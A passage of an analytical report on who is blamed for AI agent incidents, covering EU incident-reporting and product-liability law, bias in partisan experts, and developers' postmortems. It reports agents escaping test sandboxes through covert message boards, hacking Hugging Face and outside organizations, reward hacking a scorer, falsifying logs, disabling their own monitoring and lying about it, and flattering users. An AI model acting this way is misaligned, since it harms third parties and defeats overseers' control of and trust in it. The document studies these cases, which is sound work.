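Banks have a narrower reporting duty. Where other EU law already imposes equivalent reporting on a provider, Article 73 requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example, so the surname cases would count. If the system had instead approved bad loans that cost the bank €50 million, the bank would not have to report the loss under the Act.

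The investigator is thus the company that may have caused the problem. The main protection for the evidence is a rule that the provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This helps anyone who wants to rerun the incident, but the rule is limited. Once the provider has informed the authorities, the rule no longer stops it from altering the system. It also doesn't bind a deployer that rewrites a target or switches a filter back on. And if the bank is the provider, the developer hosting the underlying model is not, so the developer could retire that version without breaking the rule. To prevent this, the bank would need a supply contract in which the developer promises to preserve the model.

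The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on these reports by August 2, 2025. The Commission published a draft on September 26 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), and no final version appears to have come out since. Under the draft, an indirect causal link is enough to require a report, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance*, so a deployer's intervening mistake should not by itself excuse a provider from reporting. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* lists the reporting duty as applying since August 2, 2026. The duty probably has little effect yet, because the rules that decide which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027.

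Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act classes as having systemic risk, already have a separate duty to track serious incidents. They must report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers calls for a root-cause analysis, including the inputs to the model and any failed safeguards. If a developer and a deployer dispute the causes of an incident, the regulator may therefore receive the developer's account first.

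### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new powers on developers that were running their own agents. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organizations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

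In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk, who cites the news site Rapporteur. Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report that Stanciuc (2026) summarizes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission has said publicly only that it is assessing the replies.

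The companies may have a defense, because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market or into service. This exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that it was a stretch to treat an escaped agent as one that had been put into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) also reports an unnamed Commission official's reply that the Commission won't enforce the Act in the testing phase but can do so once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

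The official's reading makes practical sense, because hacking harms its victims whether or not the agent was being tested. But the exemption's wording depends on whether the model was already on the market, not on where the harm occurred, and an accidental escape doesn't fit the idea of a real-world test well. The Commission has a stronger argument if a company had already released the model, because the exemption covers only what happens before release. It could also argue that the Act covers some internal uses, since one of its recitals (the explanatory notes at its start) excludes purely internal uses only if they don't affect people's rights. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is out of scope.

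A developer could therefore benefit more from showing that an incident happened during pre-release testing than from any finding about its cause. If the exemption applies, the Commission cannot fine the company under the Act, whether the fault lay in the model or in the test environment.

### Compensation under the new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, unlike the AI Act, lets victims claim damages. It applies to products that reach the market or go into service after December 9, 2026, and expressly treats software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. A manufacturer can be liable even if it was not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes.

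Suppose the refrigeration agent that switched off the compressors and falsified the temperature log had been running in an EU warehouse, and a patient became seriously ill after taking one of the spoiled medicines. She would have to prove a defect, her injury and the link between them, but the directive gives her help that the drugmaker in the American example might not get. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, subject to limits for proportionality and trade secrets. This disclosure is narrower than American discovery, but if the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective.

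The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. It must presume causation if the product is defective and the injury is typical of that defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that the defect or causal link in doubt is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions, but it must then pay to investigate its own model.

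If a toolmaker built the agent on a developer's model, the toolmaker is the manufacturer and the developer is the component manufacturer. When both are liable, they are jointly and severally liable. The developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the toolmaker's product or from the toolmaker's instructions. This defence is a version of the flawed-incentives diagnosis.

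The directive treats the warehouse as a manufacturer only if it substantially modified the agent. Otherwise, the directive gives the patient no claim against it for setting the electricity target or muting the alarm. The muted alarm also does not reduce what the manufacturers owe her. A company that has paid her can seek recourse from others under national law, and the parties would argue over percentages of fault at that stage.

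Only individuals can claim under the directive, not companies, and it doesn't cover damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. The drugmaker that lost $10 million of medicine would therefore get nothing. The bank's rejected applicants would also get nothing unless they suffered something like a medically recognized psychological injury, because the directive doesn't compensate for financial loss or discrimination alone. They would have to rely on other law, such as data protection and anti-discrimination rules.

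The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have made some of these claims easier to prove. It covered claims based on fault, including claims against deployers. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. The drugmaker must therefore prove the warehouse's carelessness under whichever country's law applies.

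## Experiments on how a stake in the outcome changes a diagnosis

Most people in a position to explain an AI agent's misconduct work for someone with money at stake. The warehouse with the spoiled medicine would hire its own expert, and under the EU's AI Act a provider investigates its own system. Each would produce a *partisan diagnosis*, meaning one made or paid for by someone who gains or loses by the answer, though such a diagnosis can still be correct. Psychologists and economists have measured how much a stake biases the judgment of forensic experts, litigants and pollution auditors, but none of their experiments included an AI company's own investigators.

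### Experts who thought they had a side

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) studied psychologists and psychiatrists who assess how dangerous sex offenders are. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, the researchers offered 118 practitioners a two-day workshop on the relevant tests in return for paid consulting afterward. In the end, 108 experts scored the same four case files for pay. The researchers led some to believe the prosecution had hired them and others to believe the defense had.

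The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give the offenders higher risk scores. The largest gap between the two groups' averages was 0.85 standard deviations. At that gap, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen expert from the other group about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the experts were unbiased. The experiment had no neutral group, so it can't show which side strayed further from an accurate score.

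The experts used a psychopathy checklist, on which they judged traits such as lack of remorse, and a second instrument that mostly counts facts such as age and earlier convictions. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports that the bias was much stronger on the checklist, the more subjective of the two. In the refrigeration case, counting how many of a hundred reruns end in a false temperature log is similar to using the factual instrument. Reading the agent's written reasoning to decide whether it meant to deceive is closer to using the checklist, and allegiance would probably bias that judgment more.

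Real disputes leave more room for bias than the experiment did. Murrie and colleagues gave every participant the same files, whereas a company's expert also decides which reruns to make. The company's lawyers can also pick an expert whose views they already like. Access to the same model may limit this bias, because the opposing expert can then repeat a suspicious rerun and publish a different count.

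Asking experts whether they are impartial won't help much. In Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, Murrie said that lawyers and the public talk about hired guns, but "nobody thinks they're the hired gun".

### Litigants who read the same file

The forensic experts earned the same fee whatever they scored. Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1993), in *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining*, gave people a direct stake. They paired students as plaintiff and defendant in a case based on a real Texas lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. The plaintiff wanted $100,000. Both students read the same testimony, police reports and maps, then each privately guessed how much a judge had awarded on the same evidence. They then bargained over a settlement while mounting legal costs reduced what both would take home. If they failed to agree, the judge's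 figure applied.

The researchers paid a bonus for a close guess, so each student had a reason to guess neutrally. The plaintiffs' guesses still averaged about $14,500 more than the defendants'.

Later experiments by the same group tried to shrink this gap. In one, some students learned which side they were on only after reading the file. In another, students who already knew their side had to list the weaknesses of their own case before bargaining. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review the results:

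| Condition | Gap between the two sides' guesses | Pairs that failed to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Learned their role before reading | $18,555 | 28% |
| Learned their role after reading | $6,936 | 6% |
| Listed no weaknesses | $21,783 | 35% |
| Listed the weaknesses of their own case | $4,674 | 4% |

Each condition had at most a few dozen pairs, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the timing result suggests that the bias arises partly during reading. Students who knew their role while reading gave more weight to the evidence that favored them. Students who learned it afterward had already weighed the evidence, though a smaller gap remained between the two sides.

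If the same proportion held in the $10 million refrigeration case, the developer and the warehouse would start with sincere predictions of the court's award that were about $1.9 million apart. This figure is only illustrative, because companies employ experienced lawyers and the students were not risking their jobs.

An outside investigator could copy the late-role condition by reading the transcript and writing down a provisional diagnosis before learning who is paying. This would be hard to arrange, because the client usually supplies the transcript, which may name both the model and the deployer. A developer's own staff could not do it at all. Listing weaknesses is much easier to copy. A company could require every incident report to give the best evidence against its own conclusion, and a reader could check whether each report did.

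Warning people about the bias doesn't seem to reduce it. In another experiment that Babcock and Loewenstein review, students read a description of the bias and passed a short test on it. Their guesses stayed as far apart as before, apparently because they expected the bias to affect their opponents.

The same review describes a field study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Both sides argue by comparing their district with similar ones, so the researchers asked each side to list comparable districts. Average salaries were about $700 higher in the districts the unions listed than in those the boards listed, and strikes were more likely where the two lists differed more. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) had reported a similar pattern in the laboratory, where pairs with more biased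 ideas of a fair outcome had longer simulated strikes.

In an AI dispute, the other models that each company runs through the same task correspond to the comparable districts. Some models behaved well in *CoffeeBench* and others badly, so each company could pick the ones that suit its case. Agreeing on the comparison models before anyone runs a test would prevent this.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

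The best evidence on how to change a paid investigator's behavior comes from an experiment on factories in Gujarat, India. Plants there with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant normally hires and pays its own auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change that arrangement for a random half of 473 plants over two years.

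Under the old system's rules, the regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its certification. These safeguards did not make the reports reliable. When independent engineers took their own readings at plants under the old system, they found that 29% of audits had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Plants also reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than the measurements usually cost, so some auditors had probably not taken them.

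The experiment changed the following for the treated plants:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

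Auditors at the treated plants were 80% less likely to report a false pass. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Some audit firms, 15 of the 34 in the second year, worked under both systems at once. The improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared the same firm's reports under each system, so the audit firms had been able to measure pollution accurately all along.

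The treated plants got all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforce each other. With higher pay alone, plants could still offer side payments, and with re-checks alone, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency so that plants would rehire them. They also have some nonexperimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own. A developer that hires an outside laboratory, pays it directly and lets nobody repeat its work would be copying very little of the Gujarat experiment, even if the laboratory is formally independent.

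The re-checks are also harder to reproduce for AI. An engineer can measure the same wastewater outlet again ten days later, but no instrument can measure why an agent lied. A second laboratory could repeat a random fifth of the reruns on a preserved copy of the model. That would expose invented or selectively reported results, but not a poor inference from accurate results or an important test that nobody ran.

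Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative by the economist David Rahman, in which the person paying for monitoring secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. In AI, someone could plant a known cause of misconduct, such as a switched-off filter or a mistrained model, and see whether investigators find it. This would test their skill and honesty, although investigators who recognize a planted case might take more care with it than with a client's.

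### How people blame machines

The companies in a dispute also care how customers and the public will react to the diagnosis. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) reports eight experiments on how consumers respond when a brand causes harm. Consumers judged the brand less harshly if an algorithm had made the error than if a person had. They saw the algorithm as having less of a mind, and so as less responsible for the harm, and some of that leniency extended to the brand. This gives a deployer a reason to blame the software, as several organizations have done.

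People were less lenient when the algorithm seemed human, used machine learning, did a subjective task or interacted with customers. An AI debt collector that writes personal messages has most of these features. The 2021 results may therefore overstate how much sympathy a company would get for blaming such an agent today.

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) similarly found in a laboratory experiment that decision-makers who delegated a harmful choice avoided punishment more easily if they delegated it to a machine rather than another person.

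Observers can blame the people who work with a machine more than the machine itself. Awad and colleagues (2020) described crashes in which a human driver and an automated car shared control and both made mistakes, and participants blamed the driver more than the car. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI–human teams* (2026) discusses a bank whose lending team, a loan officer working with an AI model, rejects qualified applicants from a protected group. The officer says that she followed the workflow, and the vendor says that the model only made recommendations. The effect named in the title is that working with AI leaves the human with more of the responsibility, although intuition suggests that observers will blame the algorithm.

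These findings are compatible if people are reluctant to hold a machine responsible and look for a human nearby. That would help a company when no human is obviously involved and hurt an employee who is. The driver experiment is the closest match to the dispute between developer and deployer, and it suggests that an observer would blame whoever was visibly supervising. But the result may not carry over to a lender, which is a company rather than one person with a hand near the wheel, and whose customers may never have heard of the developer.

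BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) summarizes a study of more than 1,200 managers, who found 18% fewer errors in an AI's work when the researchers described it as an employee. They also assigned 9 percentage points less accountability to individuals and 8 points more to the AI. SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026) reports that the output was identical in every case. A deployer that puts an agent on its organization chart may therefore supervise it less well and feel less responsible for the result.

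### What people ask of a machine

Delegating to a machine can change what people ask for. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 studies that used tasks that rewarded cheating, with more than 8,000 participants in total. In the main task, participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75% when they wrote explicit rules for a machine to follow. When they only had to set the machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, 12% to 16% were honest.

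The goal setting let participants profit from a lie without writing one down. The lender that gave its collection agent a 30% recovery target is in a comparable position. It can truthfully say that no employee asked for a false court date, but the experiment suggests that this is weak evidence that everyone there wanted honest collection. The target is also weak evidence of bad intent, because companies set sales and recovery targets for ordinary reasons, and the participants could see that cheating would earn them more, while the lender's employees may not have expected the agent to lie.

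The lender could also use the study against the developer. Köbis and colleagues found that machines were far more likely than human agents to comply when participants asked outright for full cheating. Adding a task-specific prohibition reduced the machines' compliance but usually did not end it. The lender could argue that a human collector with the same target would have refused more often, though newer models have replaced the ones in the study and may behave differently.

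### Whom companies hold responsible

Surveys of companies mostly cover which executive answers for AI, and the results vary a good deal. Kervin (2026), in *CIOs get the blame when AI agents get it wrong*, reports a survey by the software company 8x8 in which 52% of technology leaders held the chief information officer accountable for agents' errors, even when others had control. Davison (2026), in *AI control gap widens as enterprise deployment scales*, reports an IBM study of 2,000 technology executives in which two-thirds of chief information and technology officers said their companies held them accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. 8x8 and IBM sell technology to the people they surveyed, and executives have an interest in reporting that they are blamed for things outside their control.

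*About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) describes a survey of 514 chief information security officers. Depending on company size, 15% to 19% said no single executive was accountable for AI governance. In such companies, nobody may have clear authority to preserve the transcript or commission an investigation after an incident.

Fewer surveys ask about outside suppliers. Startups Magazine reports one by the software company Asana in which 20% of workers blamed the end user when an agent failed, 18% blamed the IT team and 9% blamed the agent's creator. Another 39% said that nobody was responsible or that they didn't know. "Creator" could mean the colleague who set the agent up, so the 9% figure is weak evidence that workers rarely blame developers.

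HFS Research surveyed 505 executives and found that 80% considered accountability unclear when a partner company made the wrong call. It also found that the chief executive was accountable for AI day to day at 6% of organizations but came up in 20% of conversations after an incident. So some of the people who have to explain an incident will have had little to do with the agent beforehand, and will rely on subordinates and suppliers to tell them what went wrong.

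## What developers named as the cause in their own incident reports

A company that has to explain an AI incident often starts from a *postmortem*, the developer's published account of what went wrong and why. These can be detailed because developers have the transcripts, the training records and working copies of the model. Developers also have a lot to lose if the model turns out to be at fault. Between April 2025 and October 2026, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic variously blamed a training signal, badly worded instructions, an employee, outdated code, users, a contractor's test environment and the model's own dispositions.

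### GPT-4o and Grok in 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback. In a second post on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because its test scores and user trials looked good.

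OpenAI blamed its own training within days, and there was nobody else to share the fault. This was fairly easy to admit, though, because the company had already removed the faulty version.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, explained its problems differently. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok began raising "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system instructions without authorization and had got around its review process. It did not name the person. This explanation protects the model's reputation and most of the staff, but it also reveals that one person could rewrite the instructions of a public chatbot.

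In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. Musk first said that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. A few days later xAI blamed outdated code that had been active for 16 hours, and said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. The code added instructions written at xAI, including to match the tone of the post Grok was answering and not to fear causing offense. Running the same instructions on other companies' models would have shown how much Grok's own training contributed, but xAI reported no such test in its statement.

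### OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to obtain a secret string called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and offline. Instead, they turned a shared software store into a message board, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face. An unreleased research model did most of this, but copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part. On August 26, the company published a long technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

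OpenAI's technical report treats security and alignment separately. On the security side it blamed previously unknown flaws in supporting software, indirect routes to the internet and controls that needed to be more independent of one another. On the alignment side the company named four patterns:

- *reward hacking*, which means earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend
- persistence on tasks that seemed impossible
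- unauthorized communication
- agents adopting goals from one another

It did not estimate how much each cause contributed. As both developer and deployer, it had little need to.

OpenAI's best evidence about the task is its difficulty. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the problems that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198. An unsolved problem was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. This supports the view that flawed incentives were the cause, since the test demanded results that honest work might not have been able to produce.

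But OpenAI also found the behavior in training. One agent, asked to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned a reward. Out-of-bounds probing and the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication both became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI's rewards had therefore helped teach the model to cheat, a case of misalignment produced by flawed training incentives.

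The company nevertheless described the incident as "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events". That description is hard to reconcile with the rising rates, or with a finding that Fortune (2026) reported the day after OpenAI first disclosed the intrusion. METR, which measures what AI models can do, had seen GPT-5.6 Sol try to cheat so often that it could not confidently assess the model's abilities.

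OpenAI added that its normal product instructions and software can reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This estimate comes from the company's own preliminary experiments. Like the lender's court filter, these safeguards do little to explain why the model misbehaved.

OpenAI's most damaging admissions concern how its own people responded. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security alert led responders to the board again, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On July 5, after the agents' traffic had knocked out the software store, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI says the leaders handling the outage did not grasp the message board's significance. The company rebuilt the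 store and resumed its security tests on July 7. Agents broke into Hugging Face four days later, and OpenAI made the connection only on July 20, after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

OpenAI concedes that some of these signs "could have triggered an earlier response". It doesn't explain why the on-call staff gave the advice they did. The reason would matter a great deal in a negligence case, because staff who had never seen such behavior would have made a different mistake from staff who had grown used to it.

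*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not published the exact prompt it gave the agents. Without the prompt, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI told the agents to stay inside the test, and they cannot rerun the test with one sentence of the prompt changed. Forlini also found OpenAI's technical report less detailed than Hugging Face's, with no code and none of the agents' real messages, though OpenAI's summary quotes a few.

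The agents' motive is also in dispute. The technical report emphasizes that the agents were looking for solutions, while METR and Redwood Research, who investigated separately, told Forlini that the agents already had a way to produce the flags and mainly wanted to learn how to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI's summary includes both explanations. Breaking in to conceal earlier cheating is more worrying than breaking in to find solutions.

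ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) describes a late-July update in which OpenAI acknowledged that more services were affected than it had first reported. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that outsiders had traced the agents' activity to other websites, including one at Vanderbilt University.

### What Anthropic changed between July and September

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. Each model had been trying to find a flag on a fictional company's machine, in an environment built by the contractor Irregular. Anthropic's prompt told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration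 had left the connection open. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular.

Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. Anthropic said the models had "arguably reasonably" mistaken the real internet for a simulation. It did not put all the blame on Irregular, and said it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its own.

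The July account already contained facts that fit badly with its conclusion. Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company after recognizing that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Before doing so, it wrote that this would not be okay on the real internet, then decided that the internet was fake. But Anthropic took comfort from the newest of the three, an internal research model, which stopped on its own when it recognized a real company.

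A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two alignment problems alongside the operational failure and said that the company's internal security had not contributed. Anthropic acknowledged in the same post that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense and had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterward, so its claim about internal security holds only if that term excludes supervising contractors' tests. An entry the next day in the OECD's automated incident monitor, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), still gave misconfigured test environments as the cause.

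In September Anthropic withdrew its main July conclusion. It conceded that it had been too confident about the models' beliefs when its only evidence was their written reasoning. It still considered the misconfiguration the immediate cause, but now also named *biased reasoning*, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify carrying on, and *recklessness*, a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

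The count of incidents rose from three to four because the first search had missed some transcripts, which staff found while collecting files for METR. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to give up. A fault in Anthropic's harness prevented it from quitting, and it then broke into a third party's system.

The evidence for the new diagnosis came largely from reruns. For Mythos 5, investigators showed each piece of output from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be evidence of a real system, whereas the model had clearly described only 1% that way during the incident. The model could therefore recognize the evidence, but this does not prove that it knew at the time that the system was real.

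The investigators then restarted the models partway through the original transcripts, usually with one thing changed:

| Model | Change to the transcript | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | Said the target might be real 88% of the time, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before, roughly 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added a flat statement that the target was on the public internet | Never continued by the original route; looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns |
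| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder of which systems were in scope | Stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came last, 40% if it came three turns earlier |
| Research model | None, restarted where it had originally stopped | Stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of reruns |
| Research model | Inserted into its reasoning a statement that the company was real | Stopped every time |
| Opus 4.7 | None | Engaged the real company's site in 69% of reruns |
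| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing an established business | Engaged it in 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the site that access was not permitted | Engaged it in 23%, almost always only to read |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a user message prohibiting access | Never engaged it |

The Mythos 5 results are the strongest evidence against the July account. If the model had simply mistaken the internet for a simulation, signs that the internet was real should have made it more cautious, but they affected its writing much more than its actions. It did respond when there was no doubt that the internet was real, so it was not indifferent to whether the harm was real.

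Opus 4.7 is a more favorable case for a developer, because a clear instruction was enough to stop it. In July, Anthropic had said that a prompt defining the scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. But if three turns weakened the Mythos 5 reminders so much, one line at the start of a run of nearly 1,900 actions might not have lasted, although the model in these reruns was already committed to its plan.

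The research model's restraint was partly luck. If every ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions (1 − 0.945^10 ≈ 0.43). Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have continued indefinitely. When the investigators gave it a command to end a broken task without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of finding its target down. OpenAI had likewise listed difficult tasks without a safe exit among the causes of the Hugging Face intrusion.

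These experiments are limited because they start from transcripts in which the model had already misbehaved, other AI models graded most of the results, and the investigators worked for the developer. Anthropic also examined the models' internals for signs of unspoken doubt, but called that evidence weak. It released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check the analysis.

Anthropic then built new simulated tasks that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic correctly presents this as an improvement on Mythos 5, but the rates for the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were 21% and 22%, so the figures do not show steady progress. The runs also included an automated tester meant to provoke bad behavior, and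 some model outputs correctly described the environment as fake.

Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, but it did find a mistake in how it had trained Mythos 5. The company had made two versions, one of which was trained on deliberately impossible tasks and rewarded only for accepting failure. Staff worried that this training made the model lazy, found the other version more usable, and released that one. In a later experiment, a version given more training on impossible tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

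A plaintiff's lawyer would see this as the defendant's own description of a "reasonable alternative design." Anthropic could answer that its tests at the time showed only a small difference between the two versions, within the normal variation between training runs.

### OpenAI's undisclosed and unexplained cases

How a company classifies the cause of an incident can also determine whether the public hears about it. Starting in mid-May 2026, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company chose not to disclose this because the misalignment was "similar to the ones we'd shared". SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI treated the Hugging Face incident as a security breach, which has an established response process that includes telling the public. It treated the wiki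 edits as misalignment, for which neither OpenAI nor the industry had a reporting standard.

OpenAI then promised a framework for reporting such incidents. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these incidents and that "voluntary disclosure has its limits".

By October 16 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later it described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that OpenAI thought the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying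 explanation.

### Whether developers favor causes they can fix

Critics of postmortems suspect that developers choose causes they can easily repair. The main cases give that suspicion partial support:

| Incident | Cause the developer named | Who gains by that cause | Later revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | Training on short-term feedback | Nobody outside OpenAI, which could point to a quick rollback | Added the specific reward and the testers' doubts |
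| Grok on South Africa, May 2025 | An unauthorized change to its instructions | xAI, at the expense of an unnamed person | None known |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Compliance with users' prompts | xAI, at the expense of users | Outdated code and the instructions it added |
| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | Software flaws, impossible tasks and cheating reinforced in training | OpenAI gains from the first two, its opponents in court from the third | More affected sites |
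| Claude break-ins, disclosed July 2026 | A misconfigured test environment | Anthropic, partly at Irregular's expense | Biased reasoning, recklessness, a training mistake and a fourth incident |
| OpenAI agents weakening monitoring, disclosed October 2026 | Possibly over-persistence | OpenAI, if the behavior was benign | None known |

xAI's explanations fit the suspicion best, because all of them left the model's training alone. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* similarly describes the two companies' late-August reports as pinning much of the blame on minor operational mistakes and overly hard tasks. Both companies also implicated their own training, however. OpenAI said that it had rewarded cheating, and Anthropic suspected that flawed training tasks had contributed to its incidents. Anthropic had flagged more than 10% of its training environments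 for problems during a review that spring, and human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings as false alarms.

Those admissions hurt the companies in court but have some value elsewhere. Both companies cited the incidents in arguing that the industry may need to pace AI development, and a dangerous model supports that argument better than a contractor's network error does. Most of the admissions also came with a remedy, such as better training tasks or a newer model. Developers seem willing to blame the model when they can describe how they are repairing it. The strongest evidence against that suspicion is Anthropic's failure to find a root cause and OpenAI's unexplained October cases, since neither company had a complete repair to announce.

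The public record is also a poor sample. Of 24 publicly documented incidents in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 21 came from Anthropic's own reports on its models and three from an OpenAI post. Comparing companies by the number of incidents they admit to in such a list would make the company that discloses the most look the worst.

Timing, rather than bias, may explain part of the pattern. Anthropic found its three incidents within a day of starting its search and published the misconfiguration account within a week, but the reruns that overturned its main conclusion took about six more weeks. A regulator that received a report within the EU AI Act's usual 15 days would have had only the July version.

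## Organizations that said the algorithm did it

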